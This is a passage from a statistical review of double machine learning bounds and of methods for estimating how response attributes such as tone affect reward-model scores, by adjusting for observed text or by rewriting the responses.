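Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, asked how well any estimator could do if the only assumption about the nuisance functions were a bound on the learners' errors. In their structure-agnostic model, the analyst receives functions that a learner has fitted on separate data. The true functions may be anything within a certain distance of the fitted ones, and need not be smooth or sparse. The analyst does not know this distance. A method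 is minimax optimal if no other method has a smaller worst-case error.

One of their targets is the expected conditional covariance, E[cov(D, Y | X)]. In the partially linear model this equals θE[V²], the numerator of the residual regression. Suppose the learned versions of E[D | X] and E[Y | X] have root mean squared errors of up to e_D and e_Y. Then no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than

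1/√n + e_D·e_Y.

DML estimates this covariance by the average product of the two residuals, and this estimate attains the bound. If both functions have errors of 0.1, the product of the errors is 0.01. Putting the learned functions directly into the covariance formula gives an error bound that also includes the sum of the errors, 0.2.

A construction from Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, helps to explain why a cleverer method can't remove the product. Code tone as +1 for formal and −1 for informal, let the score also be +1 or −1, and compare two possible worlds:

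- In world A, no other feature of the response matters, and the expected score is 0.01 times the tone, so θ = 0.01.
- In world B, tone has no effect. Some yes-or-no feature of the response, also coded +1 or −1, moves both the expected tone and the expected score by 0.1.

The average product of tone and score is 0.01 in both worlds (in world B it is 0.1 × 0.1). An analyst who knew which feature to look at could easily tell the worlds apart. But if the feature could be any of an enormous number of candidates, many irrelevant ones will correlate with tone and score by chance as strongly as the real one does. A learner that finds no pattern and always predicts zero is exactly right in world A and off by 0.1 in each function in world B. With a million responses, DML built on that learner would report an effect of about 0.01, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.012. That result is correct in world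 A but wrong in world B, and no other estimator could do well in both.

The confusion persists only if the number of candidate features grows exponentially with the sample size. The proof allows this because a continuous covariate has infinitely many binary digits, each of which can serve as a feature. The bound therefore describes a worst case. In a real application, the two learners' errors may be only weakly correlated, and the bias may be much smaller than the product of their sizes.

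Defenders of DML can use these results to reply that if the product of errors is too large for DML, it is too large for every method that relies on the same information. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that Jin and Syrgkanis extended the optimality result in 2025 to average treatment effects, effects on the treated and weighted effects, and later to a broad family of other targets. The reply is sound, but it only ranks methods and does not help an analyst decide how wide an interval should be. Liu and colleagues note that DML stays minimax optimal even if the learners' errors never shrink, in which case the best guaranteed error does not shrink either.

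Stronger guarantees are possible for methods that make further assumptions. Higher-order estimators subtract an estimate of the bias that DML leaves behind, and they improve on DML most when the nuisance functions are only moderately smooth. A standard example is estimating the integral of a squared probability density in d dimensions. The best learner of a density with b derivatives has an error of order n^(−b/(2b + d)), which is below n^(−1/4) only if b > d/2. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite a higher-order estimator by Bickel and Ritov that needs only b > d/4. In ten dimensions, that reduces the requirement from more than 5 derivatives to more than 2.5.

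The improvement depends on the smoothness assumption being true. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that if only the size of the learner's error is known, the higher-order correction can't be guaranteed to reduce the bias meaningfully. Hu and Simchi-Levi attribute an intermediate approach to Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), whose *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* adds smoothness restrictions to the structure-agnostic model and obtains better rates for the ATE.

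The distribution of the treatment noise V can also affect whether DML's rate can be improved. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, found that the rate is optimal for binary treatments and for Gaussian noise, while independent noise with another distribution may allow a better one. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose V is symmetric and independent of X, with known variance σ², and we replace the residual V̂ in the orthogonal equation with V̂³ − 3σ²V̂. If m̂ is off by e, the average of V̂ is also off by e, but the average of the new expression is off by only e³, so an error of 0.1 enters as 0.001. However, the new equation determines θ only if E[V⁴] differs from 3σ⁴, which rules out Gaussian noise. The method also fails for an attribute that is either present or absent, because the distribution of V then depends on the propensity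 and so on X.

### Approximation error and stochastic error

More recent work splits each learner's error, treated so far as a single quantity, into two parts. The approximation error a is the distance from the truth to the nearest function the learner can represent, and more data does not reduce it. The stochastic error s comes from choosing a function using finite data. For a linear model with p terms and n observations, s is about √(p/n), so 100 terms and 10,000 observations give 0.1, and 100 times as much data gives 0.01.

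In its general definition, s measures how easily the learner fits noise. Suppose each observation is given a random sign, +1 or −1. For differences between two of the learner's functions with root mean square at most δ, let R(δ) be the expected value of the largest average product with these signs. Then s is the smallest number for which R(δ) ≤ sδ for every δ ≥ s.

Write a_μ and s_μ for the errors in learning the outcome function g, and a_π and s_π for those in learning the propensity m. The usual DML bound multiplies the totals:

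n^(−1/2) + (a_μ + s_μ)(a_π + s_π).

Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that, up to constant factors, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee is

n^(−1/2) + a_μa_π + min{a_πs_μ + s_π², a_μs_π + s_μ²}.

The lower bound holds at every sample size, but the proof that an estimator attains it requires all four errors to go to zero as the sample grows.

The proof uses four versions of the two-worlds construction, which differ in whether each learner can represent the hidden pattern. If neither learner can represent it, more data do not help, and the result is the term a_μa_π. If only one can represent it but has too little data to find it, the result is a mixed term such as a_πs_μ. If both can represent it but neither has found it, the result involves only stochastic errors.

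If a_μ = 0.2, s_μ = 0.02, a_π = 0.02 and s_π = 0.05, and we ignore constants, the DML bound beyond sampling error is 0.22 × 0.07 = 0.0154. The optimal bound adds a_μa_π = 0.004 to the smaller of 0.0004 + 0.0025 = 0.0029 and 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0104, which gives 0.0069. Most of the difference comes from a_μs_π = 0.01, the product of the outcome learner's misspecification and the treatment learner's shortage of data. DML's guarantee includes this term, but an optimal estimator can avoid it.

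Suppose these figures apply to 10,000 observations. Then give the same learners 100 times as much data, which divides the stochastic errors by 10 and leaves the approximation errors alone:

| | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, 1/√n | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| a_μa_π | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Smallest error due to the learners that any method can guarantee | 0.0069 | 0.0041 |
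| The same error in the DML bound | 0.0154 | 0.0051 |

With a million observations, choosing a better estimator makes little difference, because nearly all of the remaining error is a_μa_π. This term has grown from 0.4 standard errors to 4. A 95% interval with a bias of 4 standard errors contains the true value about 2% of the time. So when both learners stay misspecified however much data they get, the interval can become less reliable as the sample grows. The lasso in the stacking simulations by Ahrens and colleagues looks like an example, since ten times as much data barely changed its bias.

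Misspecification does less harm when it affects only one learner. If the treatment learner can represent the true propensity, a_π is zero and so is a_μa_π. The DML bound still contains a_μs_π, which is 0.01 with 10,000 observations and 0.001 with a million. Both equal one standard error, so the term never becomes negligible. The optimal bound falls to s_π², which is a quarter of a standard error with 10,000 observations and a fortieth with a million.

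DML is minimax optimal in Balakrishnan and colleagues' analysis but improvable here because the two analyses let the estimator use different information. In the structure-agnostic model of 2023, it gets only the two fitted functions. Hu and Simchi-Levi also let it use the learners' function classes, meaning all the functions that each learner could have returned.

Gu (2026), in *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation*, constructs the estimator that attains the optimal rate. DML's estimate is a weighted sum of the values Y − ĝ(X), with weights proportional to the treatment residuals. In the spelling example with shrunken propensities, the weights among clean responses are 0.25 for each of the 400 formal ones and −0.75 for each of the 100 informal ones. These weights sum to 25 rather than zero, so if ĝ is too low for clean responses, part of that error enters the estimate.

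The new method makes the smallest change to the weights that approximately balances out every mistake the outcome learner could have made. In this example, it subtracts 0.05 from each weight in the clean group and adds 0.05 to each weight in the misspelled group. The weights become 0.2, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.2, which equal the true residuals, and this removes the bias of 0.057 left by the orthogonal equation. A realistic learner has too many possible mistakes to balance exactly, so the method allows small imbalances. If the propensity is the easier function to learn, the method adjusts the outcome predictions instead and takes the balancing conditions from a separate part of the sample.

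This does not answer the sceptics' complaint, because the estimator requires the analyst to know which of the two functions is easier to learn. The best value of its tuning parameter also depends on the approximation and stochastic errors. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open how to choose learners from data when these errors are unknown.

### When one function stays out of reach

If the treatment learner never converges to the true propensity, the DML error is of order a_μ + s_μ, which is usually too large for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid.

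Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, give up on learning the propensity in this situation. They choose weights that balance the outcome learner's possible mistakes directly, and the error of their estimator is of order

n^(−1/2) + a_μ + s_μ².

They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a better rate in this situation. Under some further conditions, the estimate is asymptotically normal, so it can support an ordinary confidence interval even though the propensity has not been learned.

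The squared stochastic error changes how an analyst should tune the outcome learner. A larger neural network has a smaller approximation error a_μ and a larger stochastic error s_μ. Making the two about equal is best for prediction and also under the DML bound. Under the new rate, it is better to under-smooth, which means enlarging the network beyond the best size for prediction until a_μ is about as small as s_μ².

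For one class of functions, Gu and colleagues relate both errors to S, the network's width times its depth. In a case of moderate smoothness, and without constants and logarithms, a_μ is 1/S² and s_μ is S/√n. With a million observations the sampling error is 0.001, and the two tuning rules give:

| S | a_μ | s_μ | Prediction error, a_μ + s_μ | Error in the effect, a_μ + s_μ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
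| 10 (best for prediction) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 32 (best for the effect) | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

The larger network predicts worse, but the error in the estimated effect is five times smaller. Fuhr and colleagues' advice to choose learners by predictive accuracy is still reasonable for standard DML, whose bound depends on total prediction error, but it does not apply to these newer estimators. Held-out data can identify the network that predicts best, but they do not give separate values for a_μ and s_μ, so choosing the right amount of under-smoothing requires an assumption about how smooth the true function is.

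Gu obtains a related result when both functions are learnable but one only slowly. The estimate is asymptotically normal if both approximation errors go to zero, their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the stochastic error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The approximation error of the harder function can go to zero at any speed, provided the other is small enough to compensate.

Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney (2024), as described by Hu and Simchi-Levi, studied whether modified DML procedures keep valid inference when only one nuisance estimate is consistent, and found that the problem becomes nonregular. In general, nonregularity means that tiny changes in the data-generating process can alter the estimator's limiting distribution. An interval may then have correct coverage in the limit for every fixed process, even though at every sample size it fails for some processes.

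### Second-order corrections and a one-sided test

Minimax optimality concerns only the worst case, so a minimax estimator can still be less accurate than it could be in other cases. An estimator is inadmissible if some other estimator is never worse and sometimes better. The classic example is estimating three or more normal means from one observation each. Using each observation to estimate its own mean is minimax, but the James-Stein estimator has a smaller total expected squared error whatever the means are.

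Liu and colleagues prove a large-sample version of this for DML. For certain targets, in large enough samples, a second-order estimator's mean squared error is at most a tiny fraction larger than DML's in every case the structure-agnostic model allows, and strictly smaller in some. They prove the strict gain for cases where the learners' errors are too large to meet DML's usual rate condition. If the condition holds, neither estimator dominates.

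The result covers the expected conditional variance E[V²], the integral of a squared density, and the sum of squares of a long list of normal means. It does not cover the expected conditional covariance or the ATE. For these targets the second-order estimator is also minimax, but neither it nor DML dominates the other. The paper therefore does not prove that DML is inadmissible for treatment effects.

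The expected conditional variance shows how the correction works. DML estimates it by the average squared residual, which is too large by ‖m̂ − m‖². In the spelling example with shrunken propensities, the estimate centres on 0.1625 instead of 0.16. But the residuals contain evidence of the mistake, because they average +0.05 among clean responses and −0.05 among misspelled ones, when both should average zero.

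To use this evidence, the analyst chooses k functions of the confounders, φ₁ to φₖ, scaled to have mean square 1 and to be uncorrelated with one another. For every pair of different observations i and j, the analyst computes

V̂ᵢ V̂ⱼ [φ₁(Xᵢ)φ₁(Xⱼ) + … + φₖ(Xᵢ)φₖ(Xⱼ)]

and averages the results over all pairs. The noise in the two residuals is independent, so it averages out. What remains is the squared size of the part of m̂ − m that the k functions can express. The second-order estimator subtracts this from the average squared residual. With a single function equal to +1 for clean and −1 for misspelled responses, the correction is 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, and the bias disappears. The extra variance is of order k/n². With 10,000 observations and 100 functions, that is about 1% of the usual 1/n.

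For a variance, the bias is a sum of squares, so removing any part of it brings the estimate closer to the truth. For a covariance, the bias is a sum of products of the two learners' errors, and each product can be positive or negative. If one pattern in the confounders contributes +0.03 and another contributes −0.03, the total bias is zero, and correcting for only the first creates a bias of −0.03. The proof of inadmissibility therefore does not extend to treatment effects.

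The same correction can be used to test the null hypothesis that DML's bias is small enough, relative to its standard error, for the interval's coverage to be close to nominal. For a target such as the expected conditional variance, the correction estimates a lower bound on the size of the bias, and the analyst can reject the hypothesis if that bound is clearly too large. In the spelling example with 10,000 responses, the standard error of the average squared residual is about 0.002, so a bias of 0.0025 reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 76%.

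Failing to reject is much less informative, because the correction detects only mistakes that the k chosen functions can express. If the analyst had chosen a function of length instead of one of spelling, and length were unrelated to spelling, the correction would average zero while the bias stayed at 0.0025. Adding functions helps only up to a point, since k has to stay small relative to n. Liu and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Robins and Ritov, which implies that no test is guaranteed to detect every harmful bias, even with unlimited data, unless the analyst assumes something about the nuisance functions.

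The test is even weaker for the ATE. Products of errors can cancel, so a large correction does not prove that the total bias is large. It can still refute rate double robustness, the rate condition on the product of errors. A rejection removes the usual justification for the interval but does not show that the interval is wrong.

An analyst who doubts the rate condition could also widen the interval to allow for bias. In the case with four error figures, the ordinary interval at 10,000 observations is the estimate ± 0.0196. Adding the DML bound of 0.0154 gives ± 0.035, which is 1.8 times as wide. At a million observations the allowance makes the interval 3.6 times as wide, because the bias bound shrinks more slowly than the standard error. Liu and colleagues mention that less conventional intervals are developing rapidly, including the perturbed double machine learning of Zheng, Bonvini and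 Guo (2025), whose intervals do not have the usual 1/√n length. Adding a bias bound to the ordinary interval requires a figure for each learner's error, which held-out predictions do not provide.

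## The case for attributing reward scores by adjusting for observed text

Developers who want to know what a reward model rewards usually already have many scored responses from training and evaluation, and scoring more takes little compute. Supporters of adjustment argue that these responses are enough to find out. The analyst picks an attribute, such as formal tone, compares the scores of responses with and without it, and adjusts for the rest of the text.

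Adjusting for observed text requires no new text, whereas the main alternative, rewriting responses and scoring them again, risks changing more than the attribute. The estimate also describes responses that language models actually produce. The approach suits reward models better than human readers, whose reactions depend partly on who they are. A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, which are both recorded, so the data contain every direct cause of the score.

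Adjusting for all the words in a text violates overlap. An attribute is a function of the text, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and the treatment residual is zero. All the methods in this section therefore replace the text with something smaller, which may leave out a confounder.

### Regression on a list of features

The simplest replacement is a short list of measured features. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges another model's answers against those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled version, introduced in 2024, predicts the judge's choice with a logistic regression on the identity of the evaluated model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The published win rate is the prediction with the length difference set to zero. In the same year, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous responses,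 added a "style control" for length and formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that controlling for length substantially reorders the models in crowdsourced rankings. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark used in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, includes a length term in the Bradley-Terry model.

These regressions rank language models and estimate the coefficient on length only as a by-product. Length depends on which model wrote the response, so controlling for it deliberately excludes any advantage a model gains by writing more. An analyst who wants the effect of length on a score needs the length coefficient, and has to adjust for everything else that differs between long and short responses.

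Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, adjusted for much more. They fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes from Arena, as the leaderboard is now called. In this model, a response's value to the user depends on thirteen features, including length, lists, tables, readability and hedging. It also depends on factual accuracy, which a language model scored from 0 to 10, and on a separate constant for each of 105 language models. Users valued accuracy most, but style mattered too.

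Adding the accuracy scores was important because differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variance in accuracy. The model constants alone would not have adjusted for most of that variance. The outcome here is a human vote, but an analyst could fit a similar regression to reward scores.

Published length corrections for reward models adjust for far less. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) normalises scores and lengths within each prompt, regresses score on length across the evaluation set, and subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a flexible curve instead of a line. Neither adjusts length for other features of the response, so the fitted relationship includes the effects of any features correlated with length. In the spelling example, the same procedure applied to tone would estimate a slope of 2.2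 and subtract it, removing 1.2 points that were due to the clean spelling of formal responses. The corrected scores would no longer be correlated with tone, but the slope would overstate tone's effect.

Even the regression by Fradkin and colleagues differs from DML, because the analyst chooses the features and specifies how each one enters the model. A mistake in that form directly affects the coefficient. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) models the preferences of people and language-model judges in a similar way and describes its results as correlations only. It tested one departure from additivity, an interaction between length and the diversity of the citations, which was significant in one of ten models.

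Sometimes the adjustment changes little. *Play Favorites* (2025) measures whether language-model judges favour their own outputs. The judges' ratings rose with length, but adding a length term to the regression left the estimates of self-preference almost unchanged.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares this kind of regression with an experiment. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to language models' choices between numbers and between names. They then built pairs that differed in one feature, keeping the other identified features as constant as possible. The regression's predicted win rates for these pairs correlated with the observed rates at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5 and 8 percentage points.

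This is encouraging for adjustment, since the regression had seen only the original choices. However, numbers and names are much simpler than responses, so a short list of features can cover most of what matters about them. The experiment also held only those features constant, so a missing feature could have distorted both sets of results in the same way.

### Replacing the text with two predicted outcomes

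Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, avoid choosing features by hand. They divide a text into a part that depends only on the attribute and a remainder that also depends on other properties of the text. Only the remainder can confound the comparison. The analyst cannot observe this division, but the method does not require them to.

Let Q(d, T) be the expected outcome of a text T at treatment level d. Under their causal model, Q(0, T) and Q(1, T) depend only on the remainder. It is therefore enough to adjust for this pair, and texts with and without the attribute can share the same pair. In the spelling example, every clean response has the pair (2, 3) and every misspelled one has (0, 1). Each pair occurs among both formal and informal responses, so overlap holds.

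The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on the texts, with one output that predicts the outcome of treated texts and another for untreated texts. A third output predicts the treatment, which discourages the network from discarding information about confounders. The later steps ignore this output.
2. Use cross-fitting to obtain both outcome predictions, Q̂₀ and Q̂₁, for every text.
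3. Estimate the propensity ĝ from these two numbers alone, again with cross-fitting.
4. Compute

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ [D(Y − Q̂₀) − (1 − D)(Y − Q̂₀)·ĝ/(1 − ĝ)],

where n₁ is the number of treated texts.

The last step is a version of the AIPW estimator for effects on treated units. It compares each treated text's reward score with the score predicted for that text without the attribute, then uses the prediction errors on untreated texts to correct that prediction.

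Suppose the network shrinks Q(0, T) to 1.8 for clean responses and 0.2 for misspelled ones. The 400 formal, clean responses score 1.2 above the prediction and the 100 formal, misspelled ones score 0.8 above it, so the average is 1.12, which has the same bias of 0.12 as the plug-in estimate. But the predictions still differ between clean and misspelled responses, so the second model can learn the correct propensities of 0.8 and 0.2. The 100 informal, clean responses score 0.2 above their prediction and get a weight of 4, and the 400 informal, misspelled ones score 0.2 below theirs and get a weight of 0.25. These weighted errors add up to 60, or 0.12 per formal response. Subtracting 0.12 from 1.12 gives the true effect of 1.

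A function of two numbers is much easier to learn than a function of a whole text. Gui and Veitch prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal if the outcome predictions converge faster than n^(−1/4), which is the usual DML requirement, and some further conditions hold.

The estimand is a controlled direct effect:

CDE = E[ E(Y | remainder, do(D = 1)) − E(Y | remainder, do(D = 0)) | D = 1 ],

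where do(D = 1) means that someone sets the attribute to 1 instead of merely observing it there. It differs from the ATE in two ways. It averages only over texts that have the attribute, and it holds fixed any part of the text that the attribute shapes together with other properties. If formal answers to legal questions tend to cite statutes, for example, points for the citations would not count towards formality.

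Identifying an attribute's effect requires that the text contains all common causes of the attribute and the outcome, that readers perceive the attribute the writer intended, and that the attribute still varies when the rest of the text is held fixed. The first condition is more plausible when the outcome is a reward model's score, provided that the "text" includes the prompt.

The theorem on confidence intervals fits reward models less well, because it requires the outcome to keep some randomness given the text. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so it doesn't meet this condition. The condition may be stronger than necessary, because differences in the effect between responses also create sampling variation, but the published theorem does not cover deterministic scores.

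Gui and Veitch tested the estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review as opposed to one or two stars. They simulated the outcome so that it depended on the treatment, on whether the product was a CD, and on noise. These are the results when the true effect was 1, over 100 simulated data sets per setting:

| Noise and confounding | Bias, no adjustment | Bias, outcome predictions only | Bias, full estimator | Coverage, outcome predictions only | Coverage, full estimator |
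|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 1.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0% | 57% |
| Low, high | 2.14 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0% | 84% |
| High, low | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0% | 87% |
| High, high | 2.14 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0% | 80% |

The full estimator removed more than 90% of the confounding bias in every row. When the true effect was zero, its coverage was similar, between 57% and 81%. So the point estimates were good, but the nominal 95% intervals were too narrow.

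Gui and Veitch trace the low coverage to errors in the outcome predictions. When they kept only the 50 data sets with the most accurate predictions, coverage in the settings they examined rose to almost 95%. They could select these data sets because they knew the true outcome function, which an analyst with real data does not know.

The choice of propensity learner also mattered much more than expected from the theory, in which even a simple nearest-neighbour method converges fast enough. In the simulations, that method's intervals contained the true value at most 39% of the time, and never in two settings. Plain logistic regression did about as well as the method in the table.

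They also applied the estimator to real complaints about financial companies, to test whether politeness makes a reply within 15 days more likely. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one. After adjustment, politeness was estimated to increase the likelihood by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The change of sign shows how much the adjustment can matter, but nobody knows the true effect in these data.

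### Removing the attribute from an embedding

An embedding is a vector that a language model computes from a text, designed so that similar texts get similar vectors. Adjusting for the embedding seems a natural compromise between a short list and the full text, but a good embedding also reveals the attribute. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, therefore remove the attribute from the embedding first:

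1. Compute an embedding of every text and rotate the vectors so that the first coordinate captures the most variation, the second the next most, and so on (principal component analysis).
2. Predict each coordinate from the treatment, using cross-fitting, and subtract the prediction. A cruder version just drops the first coordinate, which in their data carried most of the information about the treatment.
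3. Use the remaining vector X̃ as the set of confounders. Predict outcome and treatment from X̃ with cross-fitted random forests, and regress one set of residuals on the other, letting the effect vary with X̃.

The second step subtracts from the confounders what the treatment predicts, which is the reverse of what DML does. The third step is ordinary residual-on-residual regression.

The identification result bounds the bias this may cause, assuming that the treatment still varies at every value of X̃. Let δ be the largest remaining distance, in content other than the attribute, between the groups of treated and untreated texts with the same X̃. Let L be the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that distance. The theorem bounds the bias by 2Lδ, and its proof gives the tighter bound Lδ. The result is useful only if X̃ still captures the confounding, so that δ is small.

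A variant of the spelling example shows how δ can stay large. Suppose spelling quality Z is now a continuous measure with the same normal spread in both groups, but formal responses average 0.6 higher. The reward is still W + 2Z. Adjusting for Z itself gives the correct effect, 1. Suppose we instead adjust for the residual left after subtracting from Z what tone predicts, which is each group's average. A formal and an informal response with the same residual differ by 0.6 in actual spelling, so their scores differ by 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, the same as with no adjustment. Here δ is 0.6 and L is 2, so the bias of 1.2 equals the limit Lδ.

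The original study had some protection against this problem because Feldman and colleagues generated its texts instead of sampling existing ones. They did this by steering, which means strengthening a chosen internal feature of a language model while it writes. They took 300 source texts from each of three datasets and generated replies at 25 steering strengths. The replies with the highest measured intensity of the feature formed the treatment group, and those with the lowest formed the control group. The researchers kept only source texts with replies in both groups and weighted the replies to balance the sources, whereas an archive of scored responses lacks this balance.

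For each setting they simulated outcomes with 200 combinations of functions and a true average effect of 5. For features that responded well to steering, the average size of the bias was:

| Model that wrote the replies | Full embedding | Treatment subtracted | First coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

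With the full embedding, the bias was nearly as large as the effect, as would be expected if too little treatment variation remained and the estimates shrank towards zero. Removing the attribute cut the bias by more than half but left it at 20 to 32% of the true effect. Subtraction could fail badly for features that responded poorly to steering. With Qwen, its average bias was 379, compared with 1.78 for the full embedding.

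The simulation also favours the method, because its outcomes depended only on the treatment and X̃, so X̃ contained all the confounding. The results show that restoring variation in the treatment helps, but they cannot show whether step 2 also discards information about confounding, as it does in the spelling variant. Losing that information is the greater concern for existing responses, because their attributes are often strongly correlated.

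### Using the generating model's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from the hidden states (internal numerical values) of the language model that wrote the text. If the model chooses its output deterministically, these states fully determine the text, so the analyst doesn't need a separate embedding model to reconstruct its content. For existing texts, the analyst asks an open-weight model to repeat each one word for word and records the model's hidden states. In practice, the method uses the state at the last token, which for Llama 3 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

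This vector also reveals the attribute, so adjusting for it directly would fail. The method learns a deconfounder, a function of the vector that keeps the information that predicts the outcome beyond the attribute itself. A neural network computes the deconfounder and feeds it to two outputs, one for treated texts and one for untreated. Training minimises only the error in the predicted outcome. A second model, fitted on other observations, predicts the treatment from the deconfounder. The AIPW score then combines the two models' predictions, using cross-fitting.

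The first stage deliberately has no output that predicts the treatment. Imai and Nakamura argue that the third output in Gui and Veitch's network makes the network more likely to retain the attribute, which destroys overlap. Omitting that output avoids this effect, but the training objective doesn't penalise a deconfounder that still encodes the attribute. Imai and Nakamura advise making the deconfounder large enough to capture the confounders but not so large that overlap fails, so the analyst has to tune its size.

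The central assumption is separability, which means that the attribute can be changed without changing the confounding features. The attribute therefore must not be a deterministic function of those features.

The simulations used 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians written by Llama 3. In one scenario, the treatment was a mention of military service, and the confounders were a topic about politics and education and the sentiment of the text. Separability was plausible here, and the new method had less bias than its competitors. Its coverage was close to 95%, even with only 1,000 texts. Estimates from repeated texts varied less than those from the original generation. The DML estimator of Gui and Veitch performed well under weak and moderate confounding but poorly under strong confounding.

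In the other scenario, the treatment and the confounder were two topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator". Separability was doubtful, and every method did poorly.

The main simulations used the same biographies in every run and varied only the noise added to the outcome. That noise resembles the variation in human ratings from person to person. With a reward model, uncertainty about an average effect would come mainly from which responses were sampled, and the main simulations did not vary that.

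Imai and Nakamura also reanalysed an experiment in which people rated real congressional candidates from 0 to 100 after reading their biographies. Of the 5,291 observations, 7% involved a biography that mentioned military service. "BERT" in the table is an older language model that supplied the text representations for the two competing methods:

| Method | Estimated effect of military service | 95% interval |
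|---|---|---|
| Internal representation of Llama 3 | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Outcome predictions only, with BERT | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| DML with BERT | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The first estimate is the most believable, because a 46-point effect on a 100-point scale is implausible and every estimated propensity in the BERT analysis was below 0.01 or above 0.99. But the true effect is unknown here too. All three methods adjusted for the same texts, yet none of their intervals overlap, so the choice of representation can change the estimate by far more than its reported uncertainty.

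An analyst could also learn a deconfounder from the reward model's own hidden state just before the output layer, without having any model repeat the text. The reward model computes the score from that state, so the state contains everything about the response that affects the score. This approach is an extrapolation from Imai and Nakamura's argument, and it would still require separability.

### Direct uses of DML on model scores

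No published work appears to apply these three estimators to reward-model scores. The evidence for them comes from simulated outcomes, human ratings and response times. DML has, however, been used for some related problems.

In *CAS*, the paper on the Causal Attribution Score, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) distinguish what contributes to a model's prediction from what would change an outcome under intervention. They use cross-fitted AIPW scores on the 401(k) survey, where the outcome is financial assets, and on a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, where the outcome is the length of unemployment. Despite the score's name, the paper does not study reward models or use any model's scores as outcomes.

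Its results do show that the two questions can have different answers. Having an individual retirement account was the second most important variable for predicting assets, but only the seventh for explaining why the estimated effect of 401(k) eligibility differed between households.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies DML to comparisons between language models. It criticises leaderboards based on a parametric Bradley-Terry model, because the model's scores can be biased if its assumed form is wrong and its usual confidence intervals are generally invalid with flexible learners. The paper's alternative, DMLRank, learns the probability of each judgement given the prompt and the probability that someone labelled the comparison, then corrects the plug-in estimate. DMLRank ranks whole models and does not estimate what any attribute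 of a response contributes. The only text it adjusts for is the prompt, which doesn't determine which models get compared, so the overlap problem does not arise in the same way.

In the closest application, *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) estimate how the wording of instructions affects a language model's performance. The treatment is a compressed embedding of the instructions, the confounders are an embedding of the query, and the outcome is a benchmark score for the answer. Gradient boosting predicts treatment and outcome from the query, and a random forest estimates how the effect of the treatment residual varies between queries. They use DML to build the resulting predictor, which they call a "causal reward model", rather than to study an existing reward model.

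Chen and colleagues report that this predictor ranks unseen instructions better than ordinary predictive models do, and that replacing it with an ordinary model leads to worse instructions, especially for hard queries. Their design made the causal part of the problem unusually easy. For mathematics, they ran all 201 sets of instructions on each of 185 queries, giving 37,185 scores, so in the full data the query carries no information about the instructions and cannot confound their effect. Subtracting the outcome prediction still helps because it removes variation due to query difficulty. Archived responses lack this design, since each has only one combination of tone, length, spelling and content.

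## The case for rewriting responses and scoring them again

A trained reward model can score any text, so an analyst can measure the effect of formal tone by rewriting a formal response informally and comparing the two scores. Econometricians cannot do the same for a job-training programme, because they cannot observe the same worker both with and without the training. Supporters of rewriting see little reason to estimate an effect from archived responses when they can test it directly.

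Rewriting needs no list of confounders, because the analyst compares each response with a rewritten version of itself. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) proves that little overlap can remain when a text representation reveals the attribute almost perfectly. Rewriting also creates the counterparts that are missing in that case.

The hard part is rewriting a response so that only the attribute changes. Reber and colleagues instruct a language model, GPT-4o, to do this. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), then rewrites the responses a second time to correct for other changes that GPT-4o makes despite the instruction.

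RATE's main target is the ATE. It also estimates the average effect among responses that have the attribute (the ATT) and among those that lack it (the ATU). These effects can differ a lot. If formal tone added 2 points to clean responses and nothing to misspelled ones, the 1,000 responses in the spelling example would have an ATT of 1.6, an ATU of 0.4 and an ATE of 1.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

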